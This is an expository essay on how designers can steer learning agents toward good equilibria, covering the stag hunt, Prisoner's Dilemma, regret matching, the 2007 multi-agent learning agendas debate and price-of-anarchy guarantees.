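# Training learning agents to reach good equilibria: game theory as a guide for designers

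## Games with several equilibria and agents that learn to play them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Examples include two firms setting prices for competing products and two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. Many games have more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium, and the players may do much better in one than in another. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium the players reach, or should reach.

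The problem becomes practical when the players are computer programs that learn from experience. The designer of such a program decides what the agent tries to maximise, how it changes its behaviour after each result, how much it experiments, where it starts and with whom it trains. These choices make up the agent's learning scheme, and the same game can end differently under a different scheme. A full list of the equilibria may be enough for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that builders of AI systems also have to bring the players together on a single good one.

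### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. A strategy is a complete plan for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, such as taking the first action with probability one half.

The first example is the stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces it to a passage in Rousseau in which a man hunting deer leaves his post because a hare runs past. In the game, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

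| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is another, since a hunter who switched to stag would drop from 3 to 0. (There is a third, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4, but it is so unstable that it matters here only as a boundary.)

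Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium. It is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. It also has the highest total welfare, with payoffs that sum to 8, compared with 6 when both hunt hare. Hunting hare is safer, however. Skyrms notes that a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt either animal will hunt hare, because hunting stag then yields 2 on average, while hunting hare always yields 3. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

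The second example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does (4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation around 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the Nash equilibrium in games of this kind, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

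This sort of failure can occur without a sharp conflict of interest. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7, where the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a small bonus, at most 4, for choosing the lower quality. At 7 and 7, both get 9. But either can then get 10 by going down to 6, which gives the other reason to go lower still, and the only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where both get 2. Since there is no better equilibrium to select, the game or the agents' objectives have to change first.

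Designers also need to state what they mean by "good". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome where one player gets 4 and the other gets 0 is Pareto-efficient, since any change that helps the exploited player hurts the other. But it is worse than mutual cooperation by total payoff (4 against 6) and by the payoff of the worst-off player (0 against 3). None of these standards counts anybody outside the game. If the two players are competing firms and "cooperation" means keeping prices high, cooperation hurts their customers.

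### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, the same two players meet repeatedly and can remember earlier rounds, so a strategy specifies a move for every possible history of play. Later payoffs are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. A payoff of 3 is worth 3γ now if it comes in the next round and 3γ² if it comes in the round after that. One can also read γ as the probability that another round will follow.

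Consider a strategy with the name grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect for ever. John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. Suppose both players use it in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. A player who goes along with it gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who defects now gets 4 once, and then 1 in every later round, because the partner will never cooperate again and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect:

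4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, that is, when γ ≥ 1/3. Defection gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so a player who gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the present one has no reason to defect, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If both players knew which round was the last, however, they would defect in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start.

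Tit for tat is a milder strategy, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but came fourteenth of fifty in a close replication some twenty years later, against a different field of entrants. With the payoffs above, two players who use tit for tat are also in equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3. Its weakness is that one accidental defection leads the two players to retaliate in alternate rounds. A patient player would do better to let the first defection pass.

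Repetition supports many other equilibria as well. Defecting in every round, whatever has happened, is still an equilibrium at any discount factor. More generally, under the folk theorem, which is a family of theorems, equilibrium can sustain any average payoffs that the game makes possible and that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to, provided the players are patient enough. In this dilemma the others can hold a player down to 1, so any feasible pair of averages that are both above 1 can be sustained.

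The result can be lopsided. Suppose the players agree on a schedule in which the first player defects while the second cooperates in odd rounds, both cooperate in even rounds, and any departure brings permanent mutual defection. The first player averages 3.5 and the second 1.5. The second still does better than under mutual defection, which yields 1, and the schedule is an equilibrium when γ is about 0.77 or more. It is also Pareto-efficient, but its total payoff and the payoff of its worst-off player are lower than under constant mutual cooperation.

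Now suppose that the first player follows this schedule and the second plays grim trigger. The second player treats the first's scheduled defection in round one as a breach, so it defects in round two. The first cooperates in that round, as scheduled, but treats the second's defection as a breach, so both defect from round three onwards. Each player's strategy is part of an equilibrium, but together they lead to about the worst equilibrium available. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn more generally that when each player picks an equilibrium slightly better for itself, the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

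### How agents learn

A learning agent does not need to know any of this theory. It plays, observes its payoff, and adjusts. Playing a game many times to learn is also different from playing a repeated game in the sense just described. In the simplest models, such as the one in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), earlier rounds affect an agent's next move only through learning, so the agents cannot use a threat like grim trigger.

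One common method is gradient ascent. The agent has adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and it changes them slightly in the direction that raises its expected payoff. In the stag hunt, the only number needed is the probability x of hunting stag. Q-learning instead keeps a running estimate Q of the value of each action. After each round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took a little towards the payoff r it received, so the new Q is Q + α(r − Q), where α is a small learning rate. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. In games with changing situations, it keeps separate estimates for each situation and adds the discounted value of the next situation to r.

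In their standard forms, both methods produce a naive learner, an agent that improves its own payoff while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. This assumption is false whenever the other agents are also learning, but it lets a designer use single-agent methods unchanged.

Regret scores such an agent after some number of rounds. It is the total that the best single action, played every round, would have earned against the moves the others actually made, minus what the agent earned. Suppose the partner hunted stag in 80 rounds out of 100. Always hunting stag would have earned 320. An agent that always hunted hare earned 300, so its regret is 20, or 0.2 a round. Under no-regret learning, average regret per round goes to zero as play continues. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because two agents that hunt hare forever both have zero regret. Against a partner who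 hunts hare, no other action would have earned more. The calculation takes the partner's moves as given and ignores how the partner might have come to play differently.

Two broader notions of equilibrium are connected to regret. Both involve a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying its instruction after seeing it. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding, before seeing any instruction, to ignore the mediator and play one fixed action. In the stag hunt, telling both players to hunt stag if a coin lands heads and hare if it lands tails is a correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 3.5 each. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, so the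 coarse kind, which theorems about no-regret learning guarantee, narrows down behaviour the least.

### Two naive learners in the stag hunt

Let one agent hunt stag with probability x and its partner with probability y. The agent's expected payoff is

4xy + 3(1 − x).

Raising x changes this at the rate 4y − 3. The rate is positive only when y is above 3/4, so a naive learner moves towards stag only if its partner hunts stag more than three-quarters of the time. The same rule applies to the partner, with x in place of y.

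If both agents start with a 1/2 probability of hunting stag, the rate is 4 × 1/2 − 3 = −1, and both shift towards hare. This lowers the expected payoff of stag for each of them, so the next shift is larger. If each update moves the probability by a tenth of the rate, the sequence runs 0.5, 0.4, 0.26, 0.064, 0. After four updates both hunt only hare and get 3 each. Every update improved each agent's expected payoff given the other's current behaviour. Each now gets more than its initial expected payoff of 2.5, but 1 less than if both hunted stag.

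A Q-learner reaches a similar outcome by a different process. Its estimated payoff for hare settles at 3, and its estimated payoff for stag settles at about 4 times the frequency with which its partner hunts stag. If both learners begin by choosing at random, the estimate for stag is about 2, so both stop hunting stag.

The threshold depends on all the payoffs in the table, not only the two equilibrium payoffs. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, each agent plays the best reply to its belief about the partner, and with the numbers used here the critical belief is again 3/4. If a lone stag hunter got 2 instead of 0, it would fall to 1/2, although the payoffs at both equilibria would be the same. Two agents with beliefs above the threshold go to stag, and two with beliefs below it go to hare. When one is above and the other below, the result depends on the learning rule. Under gradient ascent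 with small equal steps, the pair reaches stag if x + y starts above 1.5 and hare if it starts below, so one in eight of all possible starting points leads to stag. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction, and here the better equilibrium has a much smaller basin than the worse one.

The difficulty persists in repeated games. Skyrms shows that if players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection, their choice is itself a stag hunt, with grim trigger corresponding to hunting stag. With the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.4, a player should choose grim trigger only if it thinks the partner will do so with probability above 3/4, the same threshold as before. At 0.6 the threshold falls to 1/3, so more patient players need less confidence in their partner, though they still need some.

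A designer can change the agents' initial probabilities of hunting stag, how much they explore, and which partners they train with. A designer who controls both agents can start them at 0.8, and they will climb to stag. A designer who controls only one has less room. If the partner starts at 1/2, even an agent that starts out certain to hunt stag brings the sum of the probabilities only to 1.5, exactly on the boundary. Two Q-learners that already hunt stag will tend to keep doing so if they act at random in fewer than half of the rounds, and are likely to stop if they act at random more often than that. An agent trained only with a partner that always hunts stag will hunt stag too, and will get 0 the first time it meets a partner that does not.

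The objective makes a larger difference. If both agents follow the gradient of the total payoff instead of their own, the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8, and the pair that started at 1/2 now ends at stag. A designer who controls only one agent can get a similar result through its update rule. If that agent keeps hunting stag while its partner, a naive learner, adjusts by the steps used above, the partner's probability of hunting stag rises from 0.5 to 1 in five updates. The agent earns less than a hare hunter for the first three rounds, has made up the loss by the sixth, and is ahead from then on. This is an elementary case of opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour partly for its effect on how the other agents learn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching text *Cooperative Agents* describes opponent shaping as a best response to the opponent's learning algorithm rather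 than to its policy.

All of this relies on knowing the payoffs and how the partner learns. If the partner never adjusts and always hunts hare, the patient stag hunter gets 0 in every round. Designers have to decide which parts of the learning scheme to change when the game is larger than two-by-two and someone else may have built the other player.

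## From predicting how players learn to prescribing how they should

Much of the theory available to designers of learning agents comes from economists who wanted to show that people following simple rules of thumb end up in an equilibrium, because that would justify economic models that assume equilibrium from the start. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) point out in *Efficient learning equilibrium* that this purpose shaped the economists' methods. The economists usually let every player learn by the same rule, which is reasonable when all the players are people. They also worried little about how long learning takes, since human behaviour has had ages to evolve. But an artificial agent has to learn quickly, and it may face agents whose designers chose other rules.

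Someone predicting behaviour can also leave open questions that a designer has to settle. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Caspar Oesterheld said that someone using game theory to predict human behaviour can say that people will play a Nash equilibrium, and that which one depends on the people. Someone building an AI system has to pick a learning scheme at some point. In the stag hunt, a designer who gives both agents gradient ascent and a starting probability of 1/2 has chosen the hare equilibrium, knowingly or not.

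People also bring conventions to a game. Oesterheld gives the example of two pedestrians walking towards each other, who in the United States will tend to step to the right. It is harder to guess what two AI systems will do if they have never trained together. A designer can, however, change an agent's goals or source code, which makes credible commitments easier to imagine for AI systems than for humans. But such options often create more equilibria, which makes selection harder again. Oesterheld does not expect greater capability to solve the problem. In a bad equilibrium, every agent already responds as well as possible to the others, so agents trained to respond very well to their environment can still end up there.

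Most AI research has nevertheless tried to find any equilibrium rather than a good one, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give some reasons. Popular test problems are often two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and all equilibrium strategies are equally good. Another reason is that finding the best Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every such game. Finding an arbitrary one is also hard in the worst case, but theorists believe it is easier than finding the best one.

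### Five agendas

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that researchers in game theory and AI were pursuing several aims without saying which, which made their results hard to compare. The paper separates five research agendas, each judged by its own test.

| Agenda | Question | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning process compute a property of the game, such as a Nash equilibrium? | Whether it finds the answer, and at what cost |
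| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn alongside other learners? | Agreement with observed behaviour, usually in laboratory experiments |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | Whether any player would gain by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should the parts of a decentralised system learn? | The value of their joint behaviour, and the computation, communication and time they need |
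| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should an agent learn in order to earn a high reward? | Its reward against a stated class of opponents |

A learning rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. One example is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951 as a way of computing equilibria. A player counts how often its partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the partner's fixed strategy, and plays the best reply. If two fictitious players meet in the stag hunt, and each starts as if it had seen the other hunt stag once and hare once, both put the chance of stag at 1/2. That is below the 3/4 needed to make stag the best reply, so both hunt hare, and every further round lowers their estimate of the chance of stag.

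Fictitious play succeeds here as a computation because the pair has found a Nash equilibrium. It fails the cooperative test because the two players earn 6 a round between them when they could earn 8. Whether it passes the non-cooperative test depends on the opponent. Against a partner that always hunts hare, it earns 3 from the first round, and no rule does better. Against another fictitious player, a patient enough player would gain by hunting stag for three rounds instead. That would raise the partner's estimate to 4/5, and from the fourth round on both would hunt stag and get 4 each. Two copies of fictitious play are therefore not in equilibrium with each other, so the pair also fails the normative test.

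Describing how people learn requires data about people. In *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, Erev and Roth (2007) report that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict how humans learn in some multi-agent settings. That lack of foresight might make such a model a poor choice for an artificial agent.

Shoham and colleagues thought that too much research only proved that some learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium when every player uses it. The proofs mostly concerned self-play between two agents, and described the play the agents settled into rather than their payoffs. Shoham and colleagues argued that the designer of a single agent should care about its reward, and wrote that "Convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in and of itself". Powers and Shoham had earlier proposed a more demanding standard for such an agent. It should earn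 close to the maximum against a chosen class of opponents, never earn much less against other opponents than it can guarantee itself, and do well in self-play.

### Learning and teaching

A small game shows why convergence is a poor guide. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down dominates Up because it gives the row player 1 more whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply to Down is Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is Down and Left, with payoffs of 2 and 1. If the game is repeated, an attentive column player learns to choose Left when the row player keeps choosing Down, and Right when the row player keeps choosing Up. Up and Right gives them 3 and 2, which is better for both than the equilibrium. The row player can therefore teach the column player to choose Right by repeating a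 dominated action. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when there are several agents.

The row player loses some payoff while teaching the column player to choose Right. Suppose the column player uses fictitious play. If it expects Up with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p from Right and 1 − p from Left, so it chooses Right once p exceeds 1/3. After ten rounds of Down, the row player needs six rounds of Up to raise p above 1/3 (to 6/16). It loses 1 in each of those six rounds and gains 1 in every round after them, so it recovers its losses after six more rounds.

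A naive learner playing as the row player never makes this investment. Down always earns 1 more than Up, so every update pushes the learner towards Down. Minimising regret also favours Down. After a long run of Up and Right, the row player's average regret is 1, because Down would have earned 4 in each round instead of 3, even though the row player is doing better than in the equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues object to the no-regret criterion for this reason. In an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it requires an agent to keep defecting, which rules out the cooperation that two tit-for-tat players achieve.

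Teaching can leave the pupil worse off, however. If the row player plays Up just over 1/3 of the time and Down otherwise, the column player will still choose Right. The row player then averages nearly 3.67 and the column player only about 0.67. Total payoff is higher than in the Nash equilibrium (4.33 against 3), but the worse-off player gets less (0.67 against 1).

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, notes that teaching assumes the other agents learn, while an agent can learn without making that assumption. Littman and Stone had found that teachers and learners can do well together, but that several teachers in one game can be a problem.

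The number of players also matters. *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) considers a large population in which players are paired at random each round and see only their own matches. A player is unlikely to meet its current partner again, or anyone who has met that partner, for a long time. Unless it is extremely patient, it does about as well by maximising its immediate payoff as by trying to teach its partner. It therefore makes sense for the row player to give up immediate payoff by playing Up only if it will later meet the same column player, or someone who has learned from that player.

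### The debate of 2007

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the five agendas in 2007, and also published several replies, including one by Stone and another by Fudenberg and Levine. Fudenberg and Levine explain that economists put description and prediction first. They want to know when play in a given game will resemble an equilibrium, whether learning favours some equilibria over others if it settles down, and what to expect if it never does. They have little interest in the normative agenda, because assuming that learning rules start out in equilibrium begs the question.

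They do see a use for prescriptive work beyond giving advice. Human ways of learning have evolved over a long time, so a rule that is good for the player who uses it may also be a good description of what people do. In their own research, for example, studying a requirement that amounts to the no-regret criterion led them to expect that people's behaviour would fit a smoothed version of fictitious play better than the exact version. In the smoothed version, small differences in expected payoff change the probabilities of actions only slightly.

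An exchange about rock-paper-scissors shows how the two outlooks differ. The only equilibrium is to choose each throw with probability 1/3. Shoham and colleagues observe that nobody wins a championship that way (495 people entered the one in Toronto in 2005), and take this as a warning against relying on equilibria in complex games. Fudenberg and Levine answer that there is no reason to expect the winner to have played the equilibrium strategy, and that what matters is whether the population of entrants as a whole resembles an equilibrium. Both points can be right. Equal mixing breaks even on average against any opponent, so it is safe but exploits nobody. Someone coaching a single entrant will therefore want a different strategy, though someone forecasting the whole tournament can still find the equilibrium useful.

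Stone's main complaint was that all this stays too close to game theory. In simulated robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and makes a decision ten times a second from incomplete information. This can in principle be described as a game, but he saw little hope of finding an equilibrium with the methods of the time, and thought the formal description did little to help solve the problem. The practical questions were which parts of the task the agents should learn, and how. He also did not accept the suggestion that success with a single agent is little evidence of success with several. Single-agent methods may work less well when other agents are changing, but they can still serve as a first attempt, and sometimes as more.

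Other replies refined the goals. Gordon (2007), in *Agendas for multi-agent learning*, added agendas for modelling and for design, to cover the work that comes before agents can begin to learn. He also combined equilibrium selection with robustness in one research problem, which is to find learning algorithms that guarantee convergence, against a wide range of opponents, to Pareto-dominant equilibria, those that every player prefers to the alternatives. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *A Hierarchy of Prescriptive Goals for Multiagent Learning*, placed minimising regret at the bottom of their hierarchy. Minimising regret assumes nothing about the opponent, so it can guarantee only limited results. Higher up are the payoffs available to agents that could also converge to an equilibrium.

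### Preferences as a design choice

Control engineers went further than the economists or most AI researchers, because their players are devices and the engineer sets the devices' objectives. Shamma (2009), in *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems*, distinguishes applications where the players, their choices and their preferences are given, such as traffic, auctions and voting, from those where an engineer designs all three, such as data routing, mobile sensor networks and teams of autonomous vehicles. Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Game Theory and Distributed Control*, explain that a theory of societies should help with machines because in both, collective behaviour arises from many local decisions, each based on partial information.

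The prescriptive approach is meant for systems where it is impractical for a central computer to work out the best joint action and send out orders, and where each component has to act on as little information as possible. According to Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, the engineer chooses the components' utility functions, which determine what each one tries to achieve, and the rules by which they react to one another.

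Shamma illustrates the choice of utility functions with two sensors that must each watch one of two sectors. The good sensor detects an event with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. Detection is worth 3 in the high-value sector and 2 in the low-value sector. The best arrangement puts the good sensor in the high-value sector and the bad one in the low-value sector, for an expected total of 2.9. The table compares three ways of assigning payoffs, listing the good sensor first.

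| Placement | Total value | Equal shares | Own detections | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 2.90 | 2.70, 0.20 | 2.70, 0.20 | 2.70, 0.20 |
| High, high | 2.73 | 1.37, 1.37 | 2.70, 0.30 | 2.43, 0.03 |
| Low, high | 2.10 | 1.80, 0.30 | 1.80, 0.30 | 1.80, 0.30 |
| Low, low | 1.82 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.80, 0.20 | 1.62, 0.02 |

If sensors in the same sector share its value equally, the bad sensor follows the good one to collect half of the credit, and the good one keeps moving away, so no placement is stable. If each sensor gets the value of what it would detect alone, both go to the high sector and stay there, and the total is 2.73.

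Under the third scheme, each sensor gets its marginal contribution, which is the total value minus what the total would be without that sensor. The bad sensor adds only 0.03 in the high sector, where the good one already detects nearly everything, and 0.2 in the low sector. The best placement is now the only equilibrium. The amount subtracted does not depend on where the sensor goes, so any move changes the sensor's payoff by as much as it changes the total. The placement with the highest total is therefore always an equilibrium under this scheme.

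The good outcome need not be the only equilibrium, though. If both stag hunters care about total payoff, hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, because if only one switches to stag, the total falls from 6 to 3. Choosing the agents' preferences can make a good outcome stable, but the starting point and the update rule also affect whether the agents reach it.

### Who sets the schemes

In control engineering, a single designer usually sets every agent's learning scheme, as the cooperative agenda assumes. The designer has little need for an equilibrium to keep agents from deviating, because they cannot depart from their programs. Equilibria matter to the designer, if at all, because simple learning rules tend to converge to them.

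The non-cooperative agenda fits a designer who sets the scheme of only one agent and takes the others as given. The designer specifies which opponents the agent is likely to meet and looks for the scheme that earns the most against them, by teaching them if they can learn.

When there are several designers, they play a learning game in which each chooses a whole learning scheme for its own agent and responds to what the others do. Oesterheld regards this as the central case for cooperative AI, in which two companies or governments each build a system and the systems then interact in a situation that allows both cooperation and conflict. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the choice of a learning algorithm as "a basic action we take in a game we play against other agent designers".

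Stone illustrates the trouble with several teachers by referring to two "bully" agents in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A bully drives straight on until its partner learns to swerve. Two naive learners that start from random probabilities end up with one swerving and the other driving straight on. Each is equally likely to end up in either role, so each expects 2.5. The long-run payoffs to the designers are then as follows.

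| | Other designer builds a learner | Other designer builds a bully |
|---|---|---|
| **Build a learner** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| **Build a bully** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under the cooperative agenda, the recommendation would perhaps be two learners, since no other pair gives a higher total and this one treats the designers alike. But nobody can impose it, and each designer gains by switching to a bully. Under the non-cooperative agenda, the recommendation is a bully for any designer who expects to face learners. If both designers follow that advice, both are wrong about the opponent and their agents crash in every round. The advice fails because it assumes a fixed class of opponents, when each opponent's designer is reasoning in the same way.

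The normative agenda comes closer, because its question is which schemes are in equilibrium with one another. The table has two such pairs, a bully with a learner and a learner with a bully, and each designer prefers the pair in which its own agent is the bully. Unless the designers can bargain over which pair to use, they face the same selection problem as their agents.

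## Theorems about what standard learning rules reach

To compare learning schemes, designers need to know how agents using each one will end up playing. Theorists have proved the most about agents that consider only their own payoff, especially those that use no-regret learning. These theorems mostly concern how often each combination of actions occurs over a long run of play, not what the agents do in any particular round.

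### Regret matching

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced a rule called regret matching. An agent that has just played action j chooses its next action as follows.

1. It looks back at all the rounds in which it played j. For every other action k, it works out how much more it would have earned in those rounds by playing k, with everyone else's moves unchanged.
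2. It divides this difference by the total number of rounds so far. The result is its regret for having played j rather than k, and a negative result counts as zero.
3. It switches to each k with a probability equal to that regret divided by a fixed constant c, and otherwise repeats j. The constant is large enough to leave some chance of repeating j.

Suppose an agent has played ten rounds of the stag hunt. It hunted hare in six of them, and its partner hunted stag in five of those. The agent earned 18 in these six rounds and would have earned 20 by hunting stag, so its regret for not hunting stag is 2/10 = 0.2. If c is 10 and the agent hunted hare in the last round, it now switches to stag with probability 0.2/10 = 0.02. In the other four rounds it hunted stag, and its partner joined it only once. It earned 4 in those rounds and would have earned 12 by hunting hare, so its regret for not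 hunting hare is 8/10 = 0.8, and after a round of stag it would switch to hare with probability 0.08.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that their theorem can fail if agents switch whenever another action looks better, so agents need some chance of repeating their last action. For example, two pedestrians who block each other will go on blocking each other if they always step aside at the same moment.

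If every agent uses regret matching, then with probability one the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies need not converge to a single equilibrium in that set. Unless they converge to a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises, they keep leaving the set, though by distances that shrink to zero.

We can link regret to correlated equilibrium by treating the table of frequencies as a mediator's distribution. A player's average regret for playing j rather than k is then what it would gain on average by playing k whenever the mediator recommended j. If all these regrets go to zero, no player gains by disobeying, as a correlated equilibrium requires. The agents' actions become correlated without an actual mediator because all the agents respond to the same history.

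Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. It compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing some of its actions with others, while ordinary regret considers only replacing every action with the same one. If ordinary regret goes to zero for every agent but swap regret does not, the frequencies of their joint actions approach only the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a game with two actions per player, such as hunting stag or hare, the two conditions are equivalent, because replacing every move with stag changes only the rounds in which the agent hunted hare. When there are three or more actions, ordinary regret can go to zero without swap regret doing so.

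A lone designer must also allow for other agents that learn differently. An adversary who knew an agent was using the rule above could keep the agent's regret from vanishing. Hart and Mas-Colell give a variant that drives swap regret to zero against any opponents, but the agent has to solve a system of linear equations in every round. Expected regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds. A simpler rule is enough for ordinary regret. Under that rule, the agent plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret for not having played that action throughout.

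These rules require an agent to know its own payoff function and see everyone's moves. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* presents a modified rule that uses only the agent's own past actions and the payoffs received. The frequencies of joint actions still approach correlated equilibria.

### Why vanishing regret does not mean a good outcome

These theorems hold whether or not the outcome is good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that cooperate for 100 rounds earn 300 each. Each would have earned 400 by always defecting against the other's same moves, so each has a regret of 100, or 1 a round.

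Since defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, an agent's average regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated, and it can go to zero only if that share does. This is true against every partner, including one that would have rewarded cooperation. Against tit for tat, an agent that actually defected for 100 rounds would earn 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103. The regret calculation leaves out this retaliation, which is why some researchers reject regret as a standard of rationality.

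Even agents with nearly the same goals can fall into this trap. In the service game described earlier, which game theorists call the Traveler's Dilemma, undercutting leads two agents from quality 7 down to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the agents arbitrarily close to perfect alignment. They still expect typical learners to end at 0, including those that use no-regret learning, gradient ascent or Q-learning with random exploration.

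For no-regret learning, this conclusion needs the stricter condition. If the two agents always choose the same level and cycle through all eight, they average 5.5 each. Against a partner that cycles, the best single level (3 or 4) would have earned only 4.5, so neither agent has ordinary regret. Two agents could sustain this cycle by following an agreed schedule and switching to a standard no-regret rule if the other departs from it. Most designers would not build such agents by accident, but these agents do meet the ordinary no-regret condition.

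Two agents with no swap regret do end up choosing 0 almost all the time. Suppose they didn't, and let m be the highest level, above 0, that either agent keeps using in a lasting share of rounds. If the partner also chooses m in some of those rounds, the agent would have earned more by replacing m with m − 1. If the partner always stays lower, the agent would have earned more by matching the partner's highest level. Either way, the agent's swap regret stays positive.

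No-regret agents can reach the good equilibrium in the stag hunt, but they often don't. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) show pairs of learners playing a version of the game from four starting points. Three pairs converge to the equilibrium that is worse for both players, and only the pair that starts close to the better equilibrium reaches it.

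A correlated equilibrium can also give a higher total payoff than every Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability whether both drivers swerve, only the first does, or only the second does, and then privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to swerve expects 2 from either obeying or disobeying, and a driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so neither gains by disobeying. If both obey, their payoffs sum to 5.33 on average, compared with at most 5 in any Nash equilibrium. But the two pure Nash equilibria are also correlated equilibria, and the theorem on regret matching doesn't show that learners will reach this one instead.

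### Games in which every such outcome keeps part of the best total

For some games, we can prove that no-regret agents do reasonably well even if we don't know which outcome they reach. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls these games smooth. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome, usually by total payoff or total cost.

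Let W(s) be the total payoff in outcome s, and let s* be the outcome with the highest total. Imagine that each player in turn switches alone to its part of s*, while the others stay with s, and add up what the switching players would get. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s, this sum satisfies

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s).

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. Roughgarden's basic definition requires the inequality for every pair of outcomes, but it only needs to hold for one best outcome s*. The condition limits how much the other players' choices can hurt a player who plays its part of the best outcome.

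A no-regret agent earns, on average, at least what it would have earned by always playing its part of s*. Summing over the agents and applying the inequality shows that their average total is at least λW(s*) minus μ times that same average total. Rearranging shows that, in the long run, their average total is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best total. This guarantee holds even if the agents never converge to a Nash equilibrium.

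Roughgarden's examples include valid utility games, in which players choose resources such as locations for facilities. Adding a resource never lowers the total value, but it adds less when more resources are already in use. Each player's payoff is at least its marginal contribution to the total value, and the payoffs sum to no more than that value. These games are (1, 1)-smooth, so no-regret agents achieve at least half of the best total.

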